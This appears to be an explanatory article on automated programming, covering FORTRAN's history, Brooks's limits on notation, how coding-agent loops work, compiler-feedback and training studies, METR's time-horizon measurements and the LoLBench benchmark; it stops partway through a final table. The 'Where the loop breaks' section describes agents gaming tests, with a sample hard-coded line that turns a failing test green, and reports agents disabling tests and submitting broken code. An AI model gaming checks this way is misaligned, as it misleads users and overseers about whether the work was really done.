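# Automated programming and the design of programming languages by AI systems

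## What programming languages do and what it means to automate programming

A computer program is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. A programming language is a notation for writing programs, with fixed rules of form (syntax) and meaning (semantics). Automated programming is the use of software to produce programs that people would otherwise write by hand. Engineers have pursued it since the late 1940s, and what they mean by it has changed several times. In the 1950s it meant translating formulas into machine instructions. Today it is mostly done by language models, which are statistical systems that read and write text in units called tokens (often a word or part of one). A language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files and running programs is called a coding agent. People have also begun using coding agents to build new programming languages, so the subject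 includes language design too.

### One task in three notations

Suppose a shop keeps a list of its orders, each with a country and an amount, and the owner wants the total for France. A processor has no instruction for that. It can copy a number from memory into a register (one of a few storage slots inside the processor), add, compare, and jump to another point in the program. Assembly language gives these operations short names. In a simplified version of it, the job looks like this:

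```
       set   R1 to 0                  (running total)
       set   R2 to address of first order
       set   R3 to number of orders
loop:  if R3 is 0, jump to done
       load  R4 from address R2       (country code)
       if R4 is not 33, jump to next
       load  R5 from address R2 + 4   (amount)
       add   R5 to R1
next:  add   8 to R2                  (move to next order)
       subtract 1 from R3
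       jump  to loop
done:  store R1 in total
```

The programmer had to decide that an order takes up eight bytes, that the country is stored first as a number, that the amount starts four bytes in, and which register holds each value. None of these decisions is about the shop. If a colleague later adds a field to the order record, the 8 in the code becomes wrong, but the program will still store a total.

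Here is the same job in Python, a general-purpose language:

```
total = 0
for order in orders:
    if order.country == "FR":
        total = total + order.amount
```

Programmers no longer have to manage registers, addresses and jumps, because other software handles them. For many languages that software is a compiler, a program that translates source code into another form, usually machine code, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Python programs usually run through an interpreter, which executes a program without first translating all of it into machine code.

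Languages also differ in how much they check. A type system is a set of rules that classify the values in a program, for example as numbers or text, so that a machine can catch some errors before the program runs. If the shop had stored its amounts as text, a Java compiler would not build the program. Python would start the program and stop with an error at the first French order, unless the programmer had caught the mistake beforehand with a separate checker.

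A database query goes one step further:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE country = 'FR';
```

This is SQL, a domain-specific language, meaning a small language made for one kind of task. The line describes the result without a loop, and the database software picks the procedure. It may read every order, go straight to the French ones through an index, or split the work among several machines. The programmer therefore leaves the choice of algorithm to the software, along with the choice of registers. SQL suits a narrower range of tasks, however, and is not a practical language for writing a video game. Even on this small task, the query and the Python program can give different results. In a month without French orders, the Python program leaves a total of 0, while the query returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value.

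A Python programmer could write a program almost as short by using a library, which is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can call. Functions, libraries and the constructs of a language are all abstractions, meaning named, reusable pieces of program structure that hide detail.

### From compilers to language models

The step from machine instructions to formulas was once called "automatic programming". John Backus, who proposed and led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that to many programmers in 1954 the phrase meant only using short names for operations and symbolic addresses instead of numeric ones. The larger systems simulated a more convenient computer on top of the real one and ran five or ten times slower, which had convinced most programmers that no machine could write efficient code. Backus had an economic reason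 to try. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging could make up three-quarters of the running cost.

Backus and his colleagues considered the language easy to design and made it up as they went along. The compiler was the hard part. The simple way to find a table entry such as A(I,J) in memory takes a multiplication every time, but when a loop moves through the table in regular steps, a good programmer would just add a constant to the previous address. The FORTRAN compiler analysed a program's loops to find where it could do the same, and its output often astonished the people who had built it. Their preliminary report of 1954 promised, too optimistically, that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so the first release did little to check for errors.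 The team also kept estimating that the compiler was about six months from completion, until they finished it in April 1957.

Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that one FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average, and that one contract-programming company's records showed a debugged instruction costing about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as by hand. The cost figure comes from a single company and was reported by FORTRAN's chief designer, and most installations could give no accurate figures. Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem, so cutting that part to a quarter would make the whole job between 1.6 and 2.3 times cheaper. FORTRAN II soon let programmers define and name their own subprograms and put them in a library for others to call, which the first version did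 not allow.

By the 1990s the meaning of "automatic programming" had changed. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, remarked that nobody would still call an assembler or a compiler automatic programming, though the term had been quite appropriate when those tools were new. Researchers had turned to program synthesis, which Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define as automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, given some form of specification. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes one method, theorem proving, in which the user states in logic what the output must satisfy and the system extracts the program from a constructive proof that such an output exists. For example, a constructive proof that every list has a sorted version must show how to produce one, and the system can extract a sorting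 program from it. Other systems work from examples. FlashFill, which *Automatic Programming* (2024) counts among the most popular applications of synthesis, generates small spreadsheet programs from very few pairs of input and output. If a user types "Smith, J." beside "Jane Smith", it can fill in the rest of the column.

These methods were mostly limited to small programs, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 50 choices at each of ten steps, there are about 10^17 possible programs. Most systems therefore searched within a domain-specific language with few constructs, as *Dr. Boot* (2025) notes. Other systems used genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidates, mutates and recombines them, and retains the ones that score best. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023) places genetic programming between the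 deductive methods and the language models that became the predominant approach.

Language models came out of research on human language, where people had spent decades estimating the probabilities of word sequences. Researchers applied them to programming by treating source code as another language with patterns to learn. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) used the older term "program synthesis" for the new method. Users could now describe what they wanted in English instead of writing a formal specification, but they lost the guarantee that came with a proof.

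Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote in January 2023 that the hottest new programming language was English. Haldar extended the idea in *LLMs are compilers*, arguing that a language model translates English into a high-level language much as a compiler translates a high-level language into machine code. However, a compiler's source language has a definition that determines what a program means, and English has none. Rich and Waters give the example of a function that reads a string and returns the value of the octal number in it, or −1 if the string contains no such number. This seemingly complete description leaves open whether the number can be negative. If it can, the caller can't tell whether −1 is a valid result or a failure. Whoever turns the English into code has to decide, and that decision is recorded only in the code.

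One reason to keep programming languages even when machines write the code is to let people read it. Modular's *Do LLMs eliminate the need for programming languages*, published soon after the first release of the company's own language, Mojo, distinguishes three uses of a language: people use it to express intent to a computer, to express intent to each other, and now to inspect code that computers generate. Modular argued that because generated code was often subtly wrong, ease of reading mattered more than before and ease of writing mattered less. Modular had a commercial interest in promoting Mojo, and its argument depends on how much code people continue to read.

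### What a better notation can gain

The best-known answer to how much a better language could help comes from *No Silver Bullet* (1986) by Frederick Brooks, a software engineer at the University of North Carolina. It divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the thing being built, and accidental ones, which come from the means of building it. The 8 and the 4 in the assembly program are accidental. The essential part is the structure of interlocking concepts, which stays the same in any notation. For example, the programmer has to decide whether "from France" refers to the billing address or the delivery address, and whether refunds count. The choice of columns in the SQL query settles both questions, and the query can be short and still use the wrong columns.

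Brooks thought some of this complexity was arbitrary but unavoidable, because software has to conform to tax rules, institutions and other people's systems, and to change when they do.

His conclusion about notation follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of all effort that goes into accidental work. A tool that makes this work *k* times faster and leaves everything else alone speeds up the whole job by a factor of

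1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *a*). If half of all effort is accidental, even a perfect notation only doubles productivity; a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a factor of five, and he thought the biggest gain had come from that first move away from machine-level programming. Later languages had less accidental effort left to remove. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

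The arithmetic is sound, but Brooks did not measure *a*. He only said he believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. A few years earlier, Backus had taken nearly the opposite view. He wrote that conventional languages were still "very weak programming aids", and that far more powerful ones would be in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently. SQL is some evidence for Backus's view, since good database software made it practical for programmers to leave out the algorithm, but it covers only one domain, where the data is unusually regular.

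The argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. "Essential" work is inherent in the software, whether a person or a machine does it. Brooks's limit applies in full to a notation, which makes a design easier to express. But the formula does not cap the savings from a machine that proposes the design or detects that nobody has specified how to handle refunds, because such a machine saves time on the essential part too. Brooks did consider artificial intelligence, but in 1986 this meant chiefly expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and he expected them mainly to pass on the habits of good programmers to inexperienced ones. He knew that automatic programming had succeeded in sorting and in differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and the solution methods are well known, but he found it hard even to imagine how the technique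 could spread to ordinary software. Language models have since produced ordinary software from loose descriptions, so this part of the essay is out of date, though his limit on notation still holds.

### Code, tasks and the occupation

Writing code is one part of software engineering. For the shop's sales figure, the whole job might break down as follows.

| Task | In the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Whether the owner needs a total, or a warning when French sales fall |
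| Specifying | "From France" means the delivery address; refunds count as negative amounts |
| Designing | Calculate the total on request, or store it and update it with every order |
| Coding | Write the query |
| Testing | Run it on a few orders with a known total, and on a month with no French orders |
| Reviewing | A second programmer reads the change before it goes into use |
| Operating | Keep the report running and notice when it fails |
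| Maintaining | Change it when the shop starts to sell in a second currency |

Programmers work through the rows of this table more than once. Brooks thought that deciding what to build was the hardest part, and that clients could not completely specify a modern product before trying some version of it. Rich and Waters made the same point against what they called the "cocktail party" picture of automatic programming, in which an end user writes a brief requirement and the machine does the rest, in any field and without help. A brief requirement works only if the recipient knows the field well enough to fill in what it leaves out. Even for a cash machine, a complete requirement would have to list every possible error in the customer's input, the machine, the bank's computer and the lines between them, and the right response to each.

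They concluded that no system could address end users directly, work in every field and be fully automatic at the same time, because it would have to be an expert in everything, and they saw no sign that artificial intelligence was close to that. Language models, which are trained on text from nearly every field, have considerably weakened this premise. But requirements can still be incomplete however much the machine knows, because the owner may not have decided, for example, about refunds.

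Claims about automating programming can concern the code, the tasks or the occupation, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The code is automated to the extent that a machine produces the program text. By that standard, programming was already half automated in 1958, when Backus estimated that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at some sixty installations, though programmers had moved to writing FORTRAN. A task is automated when a machine carries it from start to finish, for instance from a customer's complaint to a tested correction, and nobody has to redo the result. A system could write every line of code and still not automate that task if people had to find out what was wrong and check that the correction worked.

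Automating the occupation would mean automating all the tasks in the table, cheaply and reliably enough that employers stopped hiring people for them. Rich and Waters doubted this would happen. Demand for software is very elastic, so they expected most of the gain in productivity to go into larger systems. They also expected the people who gave instructions to the new tools to become programmers themselves, as had happened with spreadsheets. Office workers could get results from a spreadsheet without help, but they then had to maintain something much like a program. Both reasons depend on people still doing the debugging and maintenance. If machines took over those tasks as well, they could also meet the extra demand, and employment could fall while the amount of software grew.

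## How coding agents write, test and repair programs

The language model in a coding agent can only produce text. To open a file, compile a program or test a fix, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the reply is a tool request, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends at the first reply without a tool request. Codex sends the whole history each time, so the model works only from the text in the current prompt, which is called its context. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for input and output together.

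### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose the shop's report is now a Java program, and the owner types: "The March total for France shows 900. A customer returned goods worth 30, so it should be 870." The faulty code adds up the orders and ignores returns:

```
int total(List<Order> orders, String country) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (Order order : orders)
        if (order.country().equals(country))
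            sum = sum + order.amount();
    return sum;
}
```

An agent might repair it like this:

| Step | What the model requests | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Request | | The owner's message, after the standing instructions, the list of tools and a description of the working folder |
| Search | Search the project for "total" | The matching lines, with file names |
| Reading | Open the report's source file and its test file | The full text of both |
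| First edit | Subtract `order.refund()` from the sum | Confirmation of the edit |
| Compile error | Compile the program | "Cannot find symbol: method refund()", with the line number |
| Second edit | Open the file that defines an order, then change the name to `refunded()` | The text of that file and a confirmation |
| Failing test | Add a test that expects 870 for March, then run all the tests | "Expected 870 but was 930" |
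| Revision | Open the March data, then change the minus sign to a plus | The orders, including a return recorded as −30, and a confirmation |
| Check | Run all the tests again | A report that they pass |
| Stop | Nothing; the reply is a message to the owner | |

The model's own requests stay in the context too, next to their results.

The compiler caught the wrong name because an order has no method called `refund`, but it could not catch the wrong sign, since subtraction is legal Java whatever the numbers stand for. The program computed 900 − (−30) = 930, and the test exposed the mistake only because the owner had supplied the right total. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. Without the owner's figure, the agent would have had to make its own oracle. If it had assumed that the shop records returns as positive numbers, it could have written sample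 orders to match, and the wrong code would have passed.

The owner's message makes up very little of the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative token counts for a similar repair by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The context holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything, including 4,200 of standing instructions and 1,800 of notes on the project. The request adds 45. Each file then adds 1,100 to 2,400 tokens, the search adds 600, the main edit 400 and the test output 1,200.

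Because the harness resends the history at every step, the total grows faster than the conversation. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *n* calls to the model send

*nc* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens altogether. With 8,000 tokens at the start and 1,500 more per step, fifty calls send about 2.2 million, although the last prompt holds only 81,500. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by caching. As long as each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, the model can reuse its earlier work, and Bolin notes that the computing cost then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation.

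This basic loop does not establish that the bug is gone. The run ends when the model writes a closing message or reaches a cap on turns or spending. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how well agents time the decision to stop. They saved the code after every step in runs by five models on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports, and later ran the official tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests. Among runs that reached a correct version, the first edit was already correct in 38–82%, depending on the model and benchmark. In the main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. Agents used most of these steps to test and reread files.

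Some of that checking is reasonable, since an agent that cannot see the official tests has to gather its own evidence, so the figures are an upper limit on what better timing could save. In 1–8% of the runs that had reached a correct version, the agent kept editing, broke the code and submitted the broken version.

### What access to a compiler adds

The compile error in the example showed the model which name was wrong and where. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested how much such messages help by themselves. They gave 16 models 699 small C programming tasks from RosettaCode, a public collection. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In one condition, each model had a single attempt. In the other, the harness ran gcc, a standard C compiler, and returned any error message with the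 faulty code. A run ended when the program compiled or after five attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Compiled, single attempt | Compiled, with gcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 | 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 48.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% |

Every model improved, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, and most of the gain came within three attempts. On the tasks that benefited most, the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Calls to undefined functions and missing main functions together fell by 87%, and syntax errors fell by 75%. These errors produce messages that point to a specific repair. The number of programs written in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%. A C compiler given Python reports many syntax errors, but none of them indicates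 that the program is in the wrong language.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the most striking result, but its first and second attempts had almost no wording in common, and an average of 338 lines changed between them. Much of its gain therefore seems to have come from starting again, and less from repairing particular errors.

The comparison also allowed five attempts with compiler feedback but only one without it. If Mistral's attempts were independent and each had a 48.4% chance of compiling, five attempts without feedback would succeed about 96% of the time, well above the 73.7% it reached with gcc. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the compiler's messages from the effect of trying again. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to give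 both sides five attempts.

Compiling also doesn't show that a program works. The team hand-checked programs for only three tasks, 48 in each condition, to see whether they worked. The compiler reduced the number of incorrect programs from 26 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the programs that were no longer incorrect worked only partially. The tasks were single-file programs, mostly with ten functions or fewer, so the results may not apply to large projects.

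### Training on work that a machine can check

Compilers and tests are also useful during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Chen, Zhao and colleagues note in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) that developers train coding agents partly in this way, rewarding code changes that pass a task's tests.

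One common version compares several attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, then subtracts the group's average reward from each. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, so training makes the choices in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. These choices include which files to open and what to do after an error message, and nobody has to label each one as good or bad. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

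The method favours work whose success a machine can test, partly because every attempt must be judged and there may be millions. A test suite can often judge an attempt in seconds or minutes, while an experienced programmer might need an hour to judge a design. The reward also depends only on what the tests measure. A machine can check the results of fixing a bug, making a program faster or translating code between languages, but it can't check whether the shop's owner needs a monthly total or a warning when French sales fall. A readable solution gets the same reward as a tangled one if both pass. The advantage of testable work is one of degree, because some skills, such as finding the relevant file in a large project, probably carry over to work without tests.

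### Agents that run other agents

In the worked example, a person wrote the request and would have written the next one. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the practice of automating these requests to mid-2025, when the programmer Geoffrey Huntley used a short script to give an agent the same goal repeatedly. By spring 2026, both Codex and Claude Code had a built-in command for this. "I don't write the prompt anymore," Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview quoted by Business Today. He now leaves the prompting to an agent that coordinates others.

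In Claude Code, a user can set a goal and a maximum number of attempts, for example that a web page must score 90 on a speed test within five tries. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that whenever the working agent tries to stop, a separate evaluator model decides whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the agent back to work. This works best when the goal can be measured with a number.

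An agent can also delegate research to a subagent, which has its own context window. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary, which keeps the main agent's context small. Another agent can review the finished change, which Anthropic recommends because a reviewer with a fresh context starts without the first agent's reasoning. However, the reviewer's independence is limited when both agents run on the same model. A reviewer that saw neither the March data nor the owner's figure could also easily approve the minus sign.

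Coding agents can also run on a schedule, so no person has to start them. Anthropic describes a routine that checks for new bug reports every hour, has agents try three solutions in separate copies of the project, and has another agent judge the results.

Anthropic estimates that a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents draw up plans first, because each has its own context. Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. An output token costs roughly five times as much as an input token, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*. Larger workflows can start hundreds of agents, and Anthropic advises trying them on a small part of the job first. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, thinks an extra specialised agent is worth its cost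 only when a task needs another opinion.

### Where the loop breaks

Many failures start with the tests. The March test in the example covers one return in one month, but not a purchase in March that is returned in April, so an agent could choose either month without failing any test. Tests that agents write for themselves are a particular problem because they can repeat the misunderstanding in the code. Cim and colleagues cite research that found such tests often accept incorrect fixes.

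An agent can also fit the code to the test. Adding this line before the function returns its result would turn the March test green:

```
if (sum == 900) return 870;
```

The report would still leave out returns in almost all other months, and it would be wrong in any month when sales really did come to 900. In training, this line would earn the same reward as the proper repair unless the developers also ran tests with other orders. Hiding some tests from the agent makes the trick harder, but the hidden tests have gaps too. Chen and colleagues also recorded agents disabling tests they were supposed to pass.

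Coding agents can lose context during long tasks. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary is about an eighth as long as what it replaces. It keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, but it drops full command outputs and can lose detailed instructions from early in the session. Claude Code then rereads up to five recently modified files, although it restores only the name of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. If the owner said at the start that nobody may alter the stored orders, that rule could disappear halfway through. Anthropic therefore tells users to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness includes with every request. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* includes task lists and progress files, which record the work outside the conversation,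 among the parts of a long-running agent. Newer Claude models have windows of a million tokens, which postpones compaction, but PHP Architect warns that agents can also drift from their goal as outdated material builds up.

Agents sometimes stop too early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up unfinished tasks as it neared its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the harness addressed this by clearing the context and letting the model start afresh.

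Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing to work on a task they cannot finish without help. Chen and colleagues took solvable repair tasks and introduced obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Across eight models, agents gathered enough evidence to show that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, yet in a third they continued until they had used all 80 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards completion, which is plausible, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person cut the share of runs that used every step from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it, and agents handed over a few tasks when they could have recovered by themselves. The handover notes nearly always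 named the obstacle, but more than a third only partly described what the agent had already done and tested.

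## How long and how hard the software tasks are that agents complete

An agent's success rate means little without a measure of how difficult its tasks were. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people. Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it, not the time the model takes.

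### From timed engineers to a horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure, which starts with tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two successes of one hour and four hours, that is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded. Each model then receives the same instructions as the engineers and attempts each task without help, usually several times.

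The next step is to fit a curve. METR's analysis assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task and *h* the model's 50% horizon, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* · log₂(*h* / *t*)

The log-odds fall by the slope *β* each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half.

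Take a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7, both chosen for illustration. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be 1.98 doublings shorter than 8 hours, and the 80% horizon is about 2 hours. The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

| Human time for the task | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
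| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The curve is shallow, so the time horizon depends heavily on the reliability the user needs. At 99% reliability, it would be about five minutes.

A 50% horizon of 8 hours could mean that the model solves half of all 8-hour tasks every time and never solves the others, or that it solves each of them on half its attempts. Both patterns produce the same curve, but trying again helps only in the second case. METR's data are closer to the first pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances of success that the standard curve assigns, the figure would have been about 60%.

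*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can identify how the risk of failure is distributed within a task, which a horizon curve cannot do. It also checked whether runs from the same batch resembled each other more than runs from different batches, because such resemblance could make a model look more consistent than it is. Across all models, pairs from the same batch succeeded together about as often as pairs from different batches, but the intervals for the most capable models were too wide to tell whether this held for them.

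### The trend and METR's update of November 2026

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the horizons that METR had published by April:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

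The speed of this growth depends on where the measurement starts. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon doubled every 196 days when models back to GPT-2 were included. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, or one doubling every 3.4 months.

The last entry in the table is very uncertain, however. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months at the lower end and 2.1 months at the upper end. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". It was noisy because METR had too few hard tasks. METR needs tasks both easier and harder than the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest in the collection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated, although METR had just enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228.

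Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026, along with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) whose title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection of tasks has more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. The human times for these longer tasks are estimates.

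*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of 3.6 at the older doubling time of 196 days. The task length and doubling time come second-hand from reporting by The Information, and the case of Opus 4.6 is a reason to treat "a working week" as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the update, the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment.

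### How much the numbers depend on the method

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in these times through to the final results, which widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because when many engineers fail a task, the times of the few who succeed understate its difficulty. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between engineers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

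The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every point on the chart shifts equally and the growth rate stays the same. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, they would have finished those tasks sooner than typical engineers, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

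Nguyen and Fithian questioned the straight line. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible curve that never falls, and fitted its shape to the data. A more elaborate version also let each task be harder or easier than its length predicted, and let related tasks be harder or easier as a group. They then fitted each version to four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict success on the remaining fifth. Both new versions scored better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy, though the advantage on some measures may be small.

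The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was only slightly harder for models than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

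Current models have horizons of many hours, so they are already past the flat stretch. It matters mainly as a warning about longer tasks. The old collection went up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond that. If there is a second flat stretch, a small improvement would raise the horizon sharply, while real progress would barely raise it if difficulty increases steeply.

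Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of how much models have improved at this kind of task, even where the labels in minutes and hours are unreliable. The horizon estimates do not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

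The link between the time a task takes a person and its difficulty for a model is weaker outside software. When METR tried to apply its time-horizon method to video understanding, human time was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed, and later research found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An 8-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete 8-hour tasks in other fields.

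### Changes to large existing systems

Many coding benchmarks use real changes from public projects. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from the SWE-bench family, most of which need only a small repair. SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks in several languages. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, compared both with their own collection, LoLBench:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lines changed, mean (median) | Files changed, mean (median) | Project size, mean |
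|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 38 (25) | 2.6 (2) | 254,000 lines |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 300 (173) | 7.2 (5) | 270,000 lines |
| LoLBench | 100 | 5,499 (2,774) | 64.9 (39) | 2.4 million lines |

A high score on SWE-bench Verified is thus mainly evidence about repairs of the size of the shop's refund bug.

LoLBench tasks start from enhancement proposals, the documents in which open-source developers describe a substantial change before anyone builds it. One such proposal was to replace CPython's parser, the part of the standard Python interpreter that works out a program's structure from its text. Proposals average 5,000 words and explain the purpose and the main design decisions. On average, though, they name only 7.3% of the classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it) that the developers went on to change. The agent has to work out where the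 change belongs and what else depends on that code. Of the 100 tasks, 48 come from compilers and other language tools, including 18 from CPython and 14 from OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java.

Each agent received the proposal and the code from before the change, and had one attempt of up to six hours without access to the public internet. Peng and colleagues then ran two kinds of tests. The first kind fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own change, so they check the new behaviour. The second kind pass on both versions, so they check that the agent has not broken anything. To strengthen the first kind, the team made deliberately wrong versions of the solutions and added tests that those versions failed. A task counted as resolved only if the agent's code passed every test.

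The team combined six models with five harnesses, which gave 28 working agents. The best two both used Anthropic's Opus 5, one in Claude Code and the other in a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent, and each resolved 14 of the 100 tasks. The median agent resolved two. All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the low scores, because Claude Code with Opus 5 fully implemented just 26.3% of the separate sections of the proposals. The model affected the share of sections completed more than the harness did, but the harness had a large effect on cost. Opus 5 cost an average of $15.30 per task in Claude Code and $43.60 in mini-SWE-agent.

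Agents most often failed because they found some of the relevant code and missed the rest. Apart from one agent that mostly ran out of time, they edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had edited. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since a correct solution might involve different files. But the result fits with how the agents spent their effort, since 60% of the steps they took before first checking a solution went to searching for the right code.

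Peng and colleagues then gave three agents the same proposals, along with a list of the files in the finished solution and a description of its interfaces (the functions and classes that other code can call).

| Agent | Resolved, proposal only | Resolved, with added specification | Sections completed, proposal only | Sections completed, with added specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 14% | 34% | 26.3% | 42.9% |
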